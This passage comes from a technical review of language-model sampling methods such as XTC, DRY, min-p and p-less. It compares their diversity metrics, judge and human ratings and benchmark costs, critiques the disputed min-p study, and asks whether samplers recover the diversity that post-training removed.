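The medium XTC setting raised distinct-2 by 8%, but it raised embedding distance by less than 1% and the other embedding measure by only 3%. The stories seem to have stayed much the same, with different wording. At ρ = 0.75 with the lower threshold, embedding distance rose by 21%, so a stronger setting can change more than the wording. Temperature 1.3 without XTC raised embedding distance by about the same amount, and the two together raised it by 54%.

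In the study's main comparison, XTC scores better than temperature sampling on every measure, but this can be true only against a temperature below 1.3. The comparison used XTC at ρ = 1 and a threshold of 0.1, which scored 0.689 on distinct-2, less than the 0.742 for temperature 1.3 in the table above.

*DiffSampling* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2025) contains an extreme example of how a metric can score nonsense as varied writing. On mathematics problems, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 with top-p at 0.9 reduced accuracy from 91.7% to 30.2%, while a length-corrected score for varied wording rose from 1.71 to 8.30. But an embedding-based diversity score fell from 0.72 to 0.58, perhaps because garbled answers to different problems resemble each other.

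### Ratings by judge models

To check quality, Weidmann and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-4o rate the texts from Gemma 3 27B from 1 to 5, without telling them which sampler had produced each text. The table shows how XTC at ρ = 1 changed the ratings on 24 pairs of texts, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A higher repetition rating means less repetition.

| Criterion | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-4o |
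|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | −0.09 (−0.41 to +0.23) | +0.05 (−0.15 to +0.28) |
| Creativity | +0.09 (−0.18 to +0.36) | +0.39 (+0.11 to +0.65) |
| Repetition | +0.45 (+0.14 to +0.77) | +0.51 (+0.22 to +0.78) |
| Varied vocabulary | +0.23 (0.00 to +0.45) | +0.28 (+0.04 to +0.50) |

Both judges' scores showed less repetition with XTC, but only GPT-4o's showed a clear gain in creativity. Neither judge's scores showed a clear change in overall quality, which the researchers took as evidence that XTC does no harm. But with 24 pairs, the test could easily have missed some harm. The interval for Opus is compatible with a loss of 0.4 points on a five-point scale.

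At the medium setting, Opus's assessments showed no clear change on any of the four criteria. Distinct-2 rose by 8%, which a reader might not notice.

Results on the other models were mixed. On Llama 3.3 70B, Opus rated the XTC texts as more creative and more varied in vocabulary, with no clear change in overall quality. On Gemma 3 12B, distinct-2 rose by 11.4%, but Opus found no gain in creativity. Its fluency rating fell by 0.21, a borderline result. With temperature 1.3 added to XTC, the fluency rating on this model fell by 0.67, although the same combination had scored best on all ten automatic measures on the larger Gemma.

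The study also compares XTC with other samplers on a ten-point scale. Opus gave XTC an average of 8.15, min-p 7.65 and top-p 7.12, and the combination of min-p and XTC scored highest at 8.32. Each score averages seven criteria, and at least three of them (creativity, repetition and varied vocabulary) reward variety directly, so XTC could score higher than min-p and top-p without producing better stories.

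### Which token to keep

Weidmann and colleagues compared XTC's rule of keeping only the least likely plausible token with three alternatives: keeping the second most likely token, keeping a random one, and removing only the most likely token.

The original rule produced the most variety. On Gemma 3 27B, it raised distinct-2 from 0.307 to 0.494 and cut repeated trigrams from 0.446 to 0.288. Removing only the top token raised distinct-2 to 0.434 and cut repeated trigrams to 0.330. The researchers call this a partial improvement and conclude that XTC needs to remove several tokens, but removing one achieved about two-thirds of the gain in distinct-2 and almost three-quarters of the reduction in repetition.

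The milder rule also stays closer to the model's original probabilities. In the earlier example of a woman who opens a box, removing only "letter" would lower the chance of picking a word below the threshold from 60% to 33%. When exactly two tokens pass the threshold, the two rules do the same thing.

This comparison's reported results cover only variety and repetition, and a rule that moves further from the model's first choices will usually do better on those. We can't tell from them whether the extra variety is worth having, so removing only the top token may be the better compromise.

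### Suppressing stock phrases

XTC can't single out clichés. *Antislop* (Paech et al., 2026) takes a more direct approach and blocks a list of phrases that models overuse. Its sampler lets the model write normally until a listed phrase appears. It then goes back to the token where the phrase began, lowers that token's probability and has the model continue from there.

Banning tokens is simpler, but preventing "shivers down her spine" this way would require forbidding a word such as "spine" everywhere, even in a hospital scene. A backtracking sampler avoids this because it acts only after the whole phrase has appeared. Paech and colleagues report that their sampler could suppress more than 8,000 phrases while maintaining quality, whereas token banning became unusable at 2,000.

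Backtracking takes extra computing time because the model discards and rewrites text. Like DRY, the method matches exact wording, so the model can still write "a shiver ran along her spine" if that version isn't on the list. Someone also has to decide which phrases to list, and a phrase that is a cliché in a story may be necessary in a quotation.

### Instructions, code and data extraction

Many continuations of a story are acceptable, so replacing the most likely word often does no harm, but other tasks leave less freedom. IFEval is a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a required format or a minimum length. Weidmann and colleagues ran IFEval on Llama 3.3 70B and counted a prompt as correct only if the model followed every instruction in it.

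| Setting | Prompts correct | Change in points | Gain in distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, temperature 1 | 81.2% | | |
| XTC, light (ρ = 0.25) | 80.8% | −0.4 | 8.0% |
| XTC, medium (ρ = 0.5) | 79.5% | −1.7 | 13.5% |
| Temperature 1.15 | 72.4% | −8.8 | 14.0% |

The researchers chose temperature 1.15 because it raised distinct-2 about as much as medium XTC did, but it lost five times as many points. They explain that a model usually assigns more than 90% probability to a token that an instruction requires. XTC leaves such a token alone, while temperature changes the probabilities at every step. This explanation follows from how the two methods work, and it is the study's best evidence that XTC adds variety with a smaller loss of points than temperature.

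The study gives no confidence intervals for these scores. IFEval has about 540 prompts, so a loss of 1.7 points is about nine prompts and could be due to chance, but a loss of 8.8 points is too large for that. The study also doesn't mention using truncation with temperature 1.15. Temperature combined with min-p would have been a fairer baseline, because min-p would have removed many of the unlikely words that a higher temperature lets in. The study reports no IFEval scores for ρ = 0.75 or 1, the settings with the largest gains in variety.

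Code generation and data extraction got worse at much lower values of ρ. The share of working programs fell significantly once ρ exceeded 0.15, and the limit for extracting information into a structured format was 0.20. Both are lower than the light setting in the IFEval test.

A simple calculation shows why the limits are so low. Suppose a program contains three places where the correct token is the most likely but a wrong one also passes XTC's threshold. XTC removes at least one of the correct tokens in 39% of attempts at ρ = 0.15 and in 88% at ρ = 0.5.

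The study is inconsistent about extraction. It gives a limit of 0.20 but also reports that the light and medium settings kept quality at or near the level of plain sampling on a set of extraction and rewriting tasks. That set had only 12 prompts, so the stricter limit is safer.

Weidmann and colleagues recommend XTC mainly for open-ended writing. They found the largest gains in variety on dialogue, branding and brainstorming prompts, and on prompts where several tokens often passed the threshold. They say XTC can harm performance on code, extraction, strict formatting and mathematical reasoning. They also acknowledge that it cannot undo sameness caused by overlapping training data or by flaws in preference training. They tested only compressed versions of open models, and they say that tests in other languages are still needed.

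### Samplers meant for both reasoning and writing

Several newer samplers are supposed to suit both kinds of task. Tan, Wu and Howard (2025), in *p-less Sampling*, propose a truncation rule with no setting to tune. It keeps a token x if

p(x) ≥ Σ p(y)²

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The right-hand side is the chance that two independent draws from the distribution give the same token. For the six words in the box example it is 0.29, so p-less keeps only "letter", which has a probability of 0.45. At temperature 2 the threshold drops to 0.20, and "key" stays too.

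The simplest version of DiffSampling sorts the tokens by probability and cuts the list at the largest drop between neighbours. In the example, the largest drop is from "letter" at 0.45 to "key" at 0.25, so again only "letter" remains. Both rules often act like greedy decoding when one word has a clear lead. This suits arithmetic, but it makes them very different from XTC, which would remove "letter".

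#### Mathematics at high temperatures

Tan and colleagues tested p-less sampling at temperatures from 0.5 to 2 on several sets of questions. These are the results for Mistral-7B on GSM8k, a set of school-level math word problems.

| Temperature | Top-p at 0.9 | Min-p at 0.1 | p-less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57.0% | 56.5% | 58.1% |
| 1.0 | 56.9% | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| 1.5 | 46.9% | 50.6% | 55.3% |
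| 2.0 | 0.2% | 45.7% | 53.7% |

The researchers summarise each method by the area under its accuracy curve across all these temperatures. P-less scores highest, with 0.562 against 0.523 for min-p and 0.438 for top-p. But few people need to solve arithmetic problems at temperature 2. When each sampler runs at its best temperature in the table, p-less leads by only one or two points, and greedy decoding reaches 57.6%. On a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, top-p does slightly better than p-less, with a best result of 89.7% against 89.2%.

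The main comparisons also used common default settings for the rival samplers. Tan and colleagues tried other settings on one model, Llama-2-7B. On GSM8k, p-less had an area score of 0.267, compared with 0.256 for the best rival at its default setting and 0.264 for a tuned rival. Most of the advantage there came from leaving the rivals untuned, although p-less is convenient because it needs no tuning.

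DiffSampling's results on mathematics are similar. Franceschelli and Musolesi first tested a 2023-era mathematics model on 1,000 problems from its training data. Greedy decoding solved 95.3%, the simplest version of DiffSampling 94.7%, and top-p 91.7%. On GSM8k, whose problems were new to the model, DiffSampling scored highest, but greedy decoding (66.4%) and top-p (65.0%) were only 1.4 points apart.

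DiffSampling's answers were also closer to the greedy ones than any other sampler's, so it gained accuracy over top-p largely by giving up variety. A second version, which must keep enough tokens to cover 80% of the probability, solved 93.0% of the training problems with more varied answers than the first. Franceschelli and Musolesi tried several values for their own method's settings, but they used top-p only at 0.9 in the main tests.

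#### Stories at high temperatures

Tan and colleagues also had models write stories from 100 prompts. A judge model compared each story with one sampled at temperature 1 without truncation, and the researchers adjusted the win rates for length.

| Model and temperature | Top-p | Min-p | p-less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, 1.0 | 62.1% | 57.5% | 55.1% |
| Llama-2-7B, 2.0 | 0.0% | 48.9% | 65.6% |
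| Mistral-7B, 1.0 | 65.7% | 66.5% | 68.9% |
| Mistral-7B, 2.0 | 0.0% | 54.1% | 60.3% |

At temperature 1, p-less ranked last of the three samplers on one model and first on the other. Each prompt had only one story, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. The advantage of p-less is much clearer at temperature 2, where top-p admits so many unlikely words that its stories never win.

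Six people, including three of the study's authors, also compared stories from Llama-2-7B. The p-less stories at temperature 2 won 58.8% of the majority votes, but the comparison was again with sampling without truncation, not with top-p or min-p at a sensible temperature. On Mistral-7B at temperature 1, p-less stories were barely more diverse than greedy ones (67.4 against 66.8) but had a higher win rate (68.9% against 60.3%).

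#### Looking ahead

Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, take a different approach with a method called EPIC. Before choosing a token, EPIC estimates how unpredictable the next few tokens would be if the model chose it. It then adjusts the token's probability:

p′(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(−αH(x))

H(x) is the estimated entropy of the continuation, and α sets the strength and direction of the change. A positive α makes predictable continuations more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Ahmed and Singh fit α for each task so that the entropy of the generated text matches a reference on average. They call the method hyperparameter-free because the user doesn't choose α by hand.

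With a single value of α, EPIC's formula always pushes in the same direction, so it can't correct both repetition and gibberish, although the EPIC paper describes the method as steering away from both. EPIC also needs extra runs of the model to look ahead, and it limits these by ruling out most candidates first.

In story writing, a judge model preferred EPIC to min-p in 58% of comparisons, to top-k in 54% and to top-p in 51%. EPIC's stories also had a lower self-BLEU than those of all three other samplers. The researchers repeated the judging ten times on the same stories, which evens out inconsistencies in the judge but not chance variation in the stories.

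On GSM8k, EPIC solved 85.4% of the problems, against 79.3% for greedy decoding, 75.6% for the better of two min-p settings and 74.4% for top-p. Unlike p-less and DiffSampling, it beat greedy decoding by a wide margin. However, the test used a random subset of the benchmark, and the percentages fit a subset of 82 problems or a multiple of 82. If there were 82, EPIC solved only five more than greedy decoding.

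Ahmed and Singh tuned the competing samplers using a judge model's preferences rather than correct answers. In the mathematics test, both min-p settings used a temperature of 1.5, which is high for arithmetic, while EPIC's α was fitted to the task.

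## Human ratings, and the re-analysis of the min-p study

Judge models disagreed about how creative XTC's stories were, and their ratings are only a substitute for readers' opinions. Researchers have collected human ratings of min-p, XTC and DRY, and have scrutinised the min-p ratings most closely. Nguyen and colleagues published their raw scores. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-analysed them in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and concluded that min-p was no better than older samplers.

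### The case for min-p

Min-p, which removes tokens far less likely than the top one, became widely known through a paper by Nguyen and colleagues at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference. The paper had the 18th highest review scores of all submissions, and the organisers gave it one of the few talks. Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p improves quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures. Their evidence came from benchmarks, a judge model, human raters and the number of software projects that use min-p.

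The main benchmark results are for Mistral 7B. GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in science.

| Temperature | GPQA, top-p | GPQA, min-p | GSM8K, top-p | GSM8K, min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.0% | 29.2% | 36.1% | 35.2% |
| 1.0 | 25.0% | 25.9% | 27.7% | 30.9% |
| 1.5 | 24.8% | 28.1% | 0.7% | 18.4% |
| 2.0 | 6.5% | 26.3% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| 3.0 | 0.5% | 24.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

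GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would get about 25%. Mistral 7B never scores much above that at any temperature. Its 24.6% at temperature 3 shows that it still names an option, but is not evidence that it can still reason. GSM8K is more informative because its answers are hard to guess. Min-p has a large lead on GSM8K at temperature 1.5, but its 18.4% is about half of what either sampler scores at 0.7.

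Larger models showed the same pattern. On Mistral Large, which has 123 billion parameters, top-p achieved the best GPQA score, 40.2%, at temperature 0.5, while min-p scored 38.2% at the same temperature. At temperature 3, min-p scored 22.8% and top-p scored 2.0%.

Some of the results for Llama models look like a copying error. With min-p at 0.1, the 3-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models have identical GSM8K scores at temperatures 1.5, 2 and 3 (75.44%, 52.08% and 2.50%). The smaller model's scores are more likely to be the wrong ones, because they would mean its accuracy rose between temperatures 1 and 1.5.

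A separate experiment tested the trade-off between accuracy and variety. Mistral 7B attempted each GSM8K problem several times. Accuracy was judged by the majority answer, and variety was measured using embeddings of the correct solutions. Across 20 settings for each sampler, min-p offered better combinations of accuracy and variety than top-p.

For creative writing, GPT-4 Turbo compared about 700 texts per setting with texts sampled at temperature 1 without truncation. Min-p of 0.1 at temperature 1.5 had the highest win rate, 56.5% ± 3.7 points. In the full results, a second run of this setting with a different random seed had a win rate of 52.9%, which is compatible with no preference, so luck probably contributed to the 56.5%.

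The summary of these results lists a win rate of 53.2% for plain sampling at temperature 1.5, which is hard to believe. In the full results, top-p at 0.9 to 0.98 had win rates of about 2% or less at that temperature, though from fewer than 100 texts per setting. Plain sampling should do worse than top-p because it keeps all the unlikely tokens that top-p removes.

### The original survey

Nguyen and colleagues recruited 70 people through Prolific, a platform for paid surveys, and kept the 54 who passed attention checks. Participants read three stories from each sampler at each setting, then scored each set from 1 to 10 for quality and for diversity. Llama 3 70B generated all the stories from the prompt "Write me a creative story?"

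At each temperature there was a low-diversity setting (top-p at 0.1, min-p at 0.2) and a high-diversity one (top-p at 0.9, min-p at 0.05). The table gives the average scores for the high-diversity setting.

| Temperature | Quality, plain | Quality, top-p | Quality, min-p | Diversity, plain | Diversity, top-p | Diversity, min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.96 | 7.67 | 8.02 | 7.66 | 7.04 | 7.74 |
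| 2 | 7.85 | 7.75 | 7.98 | 7.57 | 7.66 | 7.96 |
| 3 | 6.83 | 7.11 | 7.57 | 7.43 | 7.49 | 7.66 |

The version of the min-p paper that the conference reviewers read left out the scores for plain sampling, which made up a third of all the scores. Schaeffer and colleagues found them in the raw data. Nguyen and colleagues then added them to the results table, but their description of the survey still mentions only two samplers and 12 configurations instead of three samplers and 18 configurations.

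The omission matters because plain sampling came closer to min-p than top-p did at temperature 1, trailing it by only 0.06 in quality. In the low-diversity setting, plain sampling beat min-p on both scores at temperatures 1 and 2.

#### Redoing the statistics

The paper reported that min-p "consistently scored higher than top-p sampling across all settings" and that the difference was statistically significant. The averages favour min-p in all 12 comparisons. But the significance test pooled all the settings, including the low-diversity one, where top-p at 0.1 acts almost like greedy decoding and its sets of stories scored between 1.83 and 2.40 for diversity. The pooled result could therefore be significant mainly because top-p does so badly in that setting. In the discussion that followed, the min-p authors called the low-diversity settings experimental and told their critics to look at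 the high-diversity ones.

Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 tests on the high-diversity scores, comparing min-p with each of the two other samplers on both scores at three temperatures. Min-p's lead was significant at the usual 5% level in five of them. When researchers run many tests, some will pass by chance, so the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. After the correction, only min-p's lead in quality over plain sampling at temperature 3 was still significant.

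The Bonferroni correction is strict, so a lead may be real even if it fails the test. Min-p has the highest average in every row of the table above, for both quality and diversity, so these scores slightly favour it.

Every participant read the same three stories for each configuration, which is a bigger problem than the choice of test. We can use a test on their scores to infer whether other people would like those stories too, but not whether new stories generated with min-p would be better. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that each diversity score is a point estimate for one set of stories.

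Plain sampling gives a rough idea of how much the ratings vary by chance. It has no low or high setting, so its two sets at each temperature should come from the same configuration. At temperature 1, the two sets differed by 0.41 in quality and 0.58 in diversity. Four of min-p's six leads over top-p in the table are smaller than these differences.

The diversity scale was also flawed. It ran from "Uninteresting" at the lowest point to "Diverse" at the highest, so three interesting but similar stories could have scored well.

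The survey also asked people which sampler they preferred and why. The original paper reported that participants often found min-p more coherent and creative. Schaeffer and colleagues sorted the answers by hand and found that more people preferred plain sampling than min-p, and almost as many preferred top-p as min-p. Sorting free text involves judgement, but they published their labels. The revised paper describes the feedback only as varied.

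### Benchmarks with equal tuning

A sampler looks better if its inventors try more settings for it than for other samplers, because the best of twenty noisy scores is usually higher than the best of five. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore reran GSM8K with six settings each for top-k, top-p and min-p, using 31 temperatures from 0 to 3 and three random seeds. They tested Qwen, Mistral, Llama and Gemma models with up to 9 billion parameters, before and after post-training.

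They then drew N settings at random for each sampler and recorded the best score, repeating this 150 times for each N from 1 to 100. Min-p's best scores were largely indistinguishable from those of the other samplers.

The min-p authors objected that the prompts were in a format meant only for Llama models, although the critics had copied the command from the authors' public notebook. With the standard format, min-p scored higher on two of 12 models, and the results were otherwise the same.

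The rerun is good evidence that min-p doesn't raise the best accuracy a user can get on these problems, but much weaker evidence about its effect at high temperatures. Many of the models scored best at low temperatures, where every sampler nearly always picks the top token, so comparing only the best scores hides any difference at temperature 2.

One of the two analyses was also slightly biased against min-p. It took the difference between min-p's best score and the best score among several other samplers, which gave the others more chances at a high score. Even if all the samplers were equally good, min-p would come out slightly behind on average. The other analysis avoids this problem by plotting each sampler separately. Neither analysis measured variety, so the rerun doesn't address the experiment on accuracy and variety.

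### Judge scores and adoption figures

Schaeffer and colleagues found that the min-p paper had reported the higher of two judge-model win rates for min-p at temperature 1 (52.01% instead of 50.14%) but the lower of two for top-p (50.07% instead of 50.43%). The revised paper uses the higher figure for top-p. Picking scores this way is bad practice, but it changed little, because even the original gap of 1.94 points was well within each figure's 3.7-point margin of error.

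The critics also found that min-p had been tried with about twice as many settings as top-p and ten times as many as plain sampling. They also object to comparing samplers through a fixed baseline, because a judge that prefers A to B and B to C doesn't always prefer A to C. Two samplers' win rates against plain sampling therefore can't establish which of the two the judge would prefer.

The min-p paper's adoption figures were wrong. The paper claimed that more than 54,000 projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, used min-p, and that these projects had 1.1 million stars, or user bookmarks. Schaeffer and colleagues added up the stars of eight leading language-model projects and got only 453,000. The min-p researchers withdrew both numbers, explaining that their searches for terms such as "min_p" had also turned up unrelated code. Three of the four conference reviewers, and the senior reviewer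 who oversaw them, had praised the adoption of min-p.

The replacement figure is the number of stars given to software that offers min-p, which was 668,000 in May 2025. The critics object that this measures the software's popularity, and that most of its users may never turn min-p on. Nguyen and colleagues reply that direct usage data is hard to get. A narrower search found over 13,000 files that mention min-p next to another sampler setting. This is better evidence of interest, but it still doesn't show how many people use min-p.

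### The follow-up survey

After the criticism, Nguyen and colleagues ran a second survey with different software. They say the original software applied temperature after truncation, which weakens the effect of truncating, and that the new software applied it before. Participants read one complete story per setting instead of three short passages, with instructions to read closely and rate incoherent text lower.

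They had reason to add those instructions, because participants in the original survey gave 7 or 8 out of 10 to a passage containing the words "water cascader down massive cavern".

The table shows the new quality scores. Plain sampling has two because it supplied a story for each of the two diversity settings.

| Temperature | Plain | Top-p 0.9 | Top-p 0.95 | Min-p 0.1 | Min-p 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
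| 1 | 7.43 and 7.20 | 6.67 | 7.20 | 7.57 | 7.33 |
| 2 | 1.03 and 1.30 | 7.37 | 1.37 | 7.50 | 6.03 |
| 3 | 1.03 and 1.00 | 1.23 | 1.03 | 5.80 | 1.27 |

Min-p at 0.1 still produced a tolerable story at temperature 3, when every other setting had collapsed. But min-p can also fail. When temperature T is applied before min-p at m, the sampler keeps every token whose original probability was at least m^T times the top token's. At temperature 2, this cut-off is 1/100 for min-p at 0.1 and 1/400 for min-p at 0.05. At temperature 3, it is 1/1,000 and 1/8,000. The quality scores fall with the cut-off, from 7.50 at 1/100 to 1.27 at 1/8,000.

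The change in the order of operations can't explain all the differences between the surveys. Plain sampling removes no tokens, so the order doesn't affect it, yet its quality score at temperature 2 fell from about 7.8 to about 1.2. The stricter instructions may account for part of the drop. The original software may also have removed unlikely tokens by default, even for plain sampling. Roush and colleagues also list that software, Hugging Face's library, among the programs that apply temperature first.

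With one story per setting, chance affects the scores even more than before. Top-p at 0.9 scored 7.37 at temperature 2. That may have been luck, since Llama 3.1 70B got only 7.8% on GPQA with the same sampler settings, far worse than guessing.

Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p clearly outscores the other samplers only at settings where scores are low. At each sampler's best setting in the survey, the quality score is 7.57 for min-p, 7.43 for plain sampling and 7.37 for top-p, with standard errors of 0.2 to 0.3. On this evidence, someone who wants the best possible story has no clear reason to choose min-p.

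The paper reports a diversity score of 7.80 for min-p at 0.05 and temperature 2. This is the highest score it reports in the survey and would be a reason to raise the temperature, but the critics calculate 5.80 from the posted data. The revised paper still reports 7.80, although it now acknowledges that absolute quality at high temperatures can be lower than at the best low-temperature settings.

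### What is left of the dispute

The critics are right about the omitted scores, the pooled test and the adoption figures. Little evidence supports the claim that people clearly prefer min-p to other samplers at ordinary temperatures.

The evidence from Schaeffer and colleagues shows that the original studies failed to establish that min-p improves quality, diversity or the trade-off between them. Their conclusion that min-p does not improve any of these is too strong. In their discussion, they write that more research is needed to confirm that all samplers perform about equally well with equal tuning, and that the data weakly suggest a benefit at high temperatures.

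Results from Tan and colleagues, who were promoting a rival sampler, fit this more cautious reading. On GSM8K with Mistral-7B, top-p and min-p were about equal at their best temperatures, but at temperature 2 the model still solved many problems with min-p and not with top-p.

Nguyen and colleagues also cite two outside tests in their favour. They say the developers of top-nσ reproduced the benchmark gains at medium to high temperatures. In Ilya Gusev's test on a creative-writing benchmark, min-p at temperature 1.5 scored 62 and a baseline at temperature 1 scored 51.5. Gusev's result is more interesting because the baseline ran at an ordinary temperature, but it doesn't show how a well-tuned top-p would have done.

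So a user who keeps the temperature near 1 probably gains little from min-p. Min-p helps keep text readable at temperatures of 1.5 or 2, though it is less clear that raising the temperature that far is worthwhile.

### What people thought of XTC

The human studies of XTC and DRY use many texts per sampler, which avoids the main flaw of the min-p surveys. Allen Roush and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv co-wrote the min-p paper and also the XTC and DRY papers, so an outside check of the raw ratings would be valuable here too.

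Weidmann and colleagues took 100 prompts from a public creative-writing benchmark and had Gemma 3 27B answer each one twice, once with plain sampling at temperature 1 and once with XTC. The raters were 150 experienced workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Three workers compared each pair without knowing which sampler had produced which text, for a total of 300 comparisons, or about two per worker.

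The raters found the XTC text more creative and interesting in 62.3% of comparisons and the plain text in 21.0%. The other 16.7% were ties. For general quality and fluency, they preferred the plain text in 15.6% of comparisons and chose XTC or a tie in the rest.

The lead in creativity is too large to attribute to chance. Three workers judged each pair, so the 300 comparisons are not fully independent. But counting each pair only once still gives a split of about 62 to 21, which would be very unlikely if readers had no preference.

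This result is much clearer than those from the judge models. Claude Opus 4.7's scores showed no clear gain in creativity from the same XTC setting on the same model. People may notice a difference more easily when they compare two texts side by side than when they score one at a time, as the judge models did. The prompts also differed.

However, the raters saw only the strongest setting, in which XTC acts at every opportunity (ρ = 1). The reassuring instruction-following scores come from ρ = 0.25 and ρ = 0.5, on Llama 3.3 70B instead of Gemma. The study therefore doesn't show that any one configuration is both clearly more creative and almost as good at following instructions.

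XTC was also compared only with plain sampling. Temperature 1.3 made Gemma's stories more varied too, and raters might have liked those just as much. Length may also have affected the ratings, because XTC can make stories longer by removing the token that ends a text, and people sometimes prefer longer stories.

### What people thought of DRY

For DRY, *Don't Repeat Yourself* describes a blind study of 600 pairs of texts from Qwen 2.5-7B, again with three Mechanical Turk workers per pair. The workers judged fluency, avoidance of loops and preservation of formatting separately.

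| Comparison | DRY preferred | Tie | Other preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding loops, against no control | 48% | 45% | 7% |
| Preserving formatting, against a repetition penalty of 1.15 | 64% | 28% | 8% |

Compared with no repetition control, DRY made no clear difference to fluency or formatting. The high share of ties on loops makes sense because many texts don't loop even without DRY. The result also agrees with the benchmark's automatic measure of copying.

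The formatting result is expected, given DRY's sequence breakers. Some raters wrote that the repetition penalty "broke bulleted lists" or caused errors in speakers' names. A weaker penalty would have done less damage, and Chen and Wang found that a penalty of 1.1 beat DRY on one model's structured output. The 64% therefore applies to a fairly strong penalty, not to repetition penalties in general.

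The pairs came from prompts meant to provoke loops, prompts for structured formatting and ordinary prompts. They did not include the benchmark's requests for exact quotations or for necessary repetition, such as refrains, which are the tasks on which DRY should do worst. Chen and Wang found that most requests for exact repetition fail with DRY, and a rater who had asked for a quotation would surely have noticed the failure.

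### How the designs compare

| | Min-p, original survey | Min-p, follow-up | XTC | DRY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with | Plain sampling, top-p | Plain sampling, top-p | Plain sampling | No control, repetition penalty |
| Method | Scores from 1 to 10 | Scores from 1 to 10 | Choice between two texts | Choice between two texts |
| Texts | 3 per configuration | 1 per configuration | 100 pairs | 600 pairs |
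| Agreement among raters | Not given | Not given | 0.58 and 0.44 | 0.68 |

The agreement figures are on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. XTC has one figure for creativity and one for quality. The creativity figure of 0.58 means that two people judging the same pair agreed about 77% of the time, given how often raters chose each answer. That is high for a matter of taste. The figure for DRY uses a slightly different formula, Krippendorff's alpha. By a common rule of thumb, values between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative conclusions. Raters should agree more easily about loops than about creativity, because anyone who reads the text can see a loop.

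None of these figures measures how similar a sampler's answers are to each other. Suppose plain sampling always produces a story about a lighthouse keeper, and XTC always produces one about a clockmaker. Raters shown one of each might always choose the clockmaker story and call it more creative. XTC would then win 100% of the comparisons, but a user who asked it for twenty stories would get twenty about a clockmaker.

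The automatic scores make this unlikely for XTC at ρ = 1, but the preference ratings can't rule it out, because the raters never saw two XTC answers to the same prompt. Weidmann and colleagues also cite research finding that writing with language models makes different people's texts more alike, even when each text seems varied.

Raters have to read several answers to the same prompt to detect sameness. Only the original min-p survey had them do this, showing three stories per set. The follow-up asked for a diversity score but showed only one story for each setting, so the score can't have measured how much the stories differed. A better survey would show each rater a fresh set of perhaps ten stories from one sampler and ask how many different plots they contain.

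Comments from the original survey suggest what such a test might find. One participant thought plain sampling gave the most varied stories but rated all three samplers about equally creative, because they "almost always talk about stories set in extraterrestrial worlds".

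## Do samplers recover what alignment training removed?

People blame post-training for sameness in models' writing, such as stories that almost always take place on other worlds, and some advocates of samplers believe that better sampling can undo this sameness. A researcher who co-wrote the min-p paper said in a 2025 online discussion that sampling turns "an uncreative model into a creative model". Someone else replied that post-training narrows the model before the output stage, where samplers work.

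A sampler might make an aligned model's wording more varied, make its ideas more varied, or let it solve tasks that it fails without the sampler. Each of these counts as recovery only if the base model had that variety or ability and post-training removed it. Other gains may still be useful.

### How the worry began

The worry goes back to *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong by a pseudonymous researcher called janus. The post described text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that gave nearly the same answer every time to questions with many possible answers. When asked for a random number, for example, it favoured one number far more strongly than the base model did. At first, janus blamed this mode collapse on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer. But janus later learned that OpenAI hadn't trained the model that way, so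 mode collapse can occur without that method.

*A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (Shi et al., 2024) compared decoding methods on base and aligned models of the Llama 2 generation. The choice of method generally mattered less for the aligned models. This makes sense if an aligned model puts most of its probability on a few tokens, which leaves a sampler little to change. Those models are now several generations old, and the study didn't separate the stages of post-training.

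### More varied wording

To find out what post-training removes, researchers have to test the same model before and after each stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) does this with Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers published the weights from every stage. The study tests 13 versions with 7 billion parameters on 15 sets of prompts, including stories, summaries, mathematics and questions about values. Each version answered every prompt 16 times, at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95.

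Two of the finished models are assistants, Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly. Semantic diversity, measured as the average distance between the embeddings of answers to the same prompt, fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. By a related measure, 16 answers from the base model were as varied as about 3.4 completely different answers, compared with about 1.8 for 16 answers from the assistants.

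Lexical diversity, however, stayed about the same or rose. On story prompts, Think's wording was more varied than the base model's (0.80 compared with 0.23), but its stories were less varied in content (semantic diversity of 0.20 compared with 0.54).

This counts against samplers that mainly change the wording, as XTC did at its medium setting, because the aligned model's wording is already varied.

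Some of the rise in lexical diversity may only mean that Think loops less than the base model. Base models loop easily at low temperatures, and the developers recommend temperature 1 for this one. Repeated sentences lower the lexical diversity score. The fall in semantic diversity is less likely to be an artefact of the settings. Changing the base model from its recommended settings to the study's lowered its semantic diversity by only 11%, so the gap would have been slightly larger at the recommended settings.

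Samplers can make an aligned model's wording more varied. But post-training doesn't seem to have reduced that variety in these models, so there was little to recover.

### More varied ideas

Post-training made the models' ideas less varied. The Olmo developers trained both assistants in three stages: supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers; preference optimisation, where it learns to make preferred answers more likely than rejected ones; and reinforcement learning, where it is rewarded for good answers, such as correct solutions. A third group of models, called RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows how much of the base model's semantic diversity each stage removed or added.

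| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7% | 93% |

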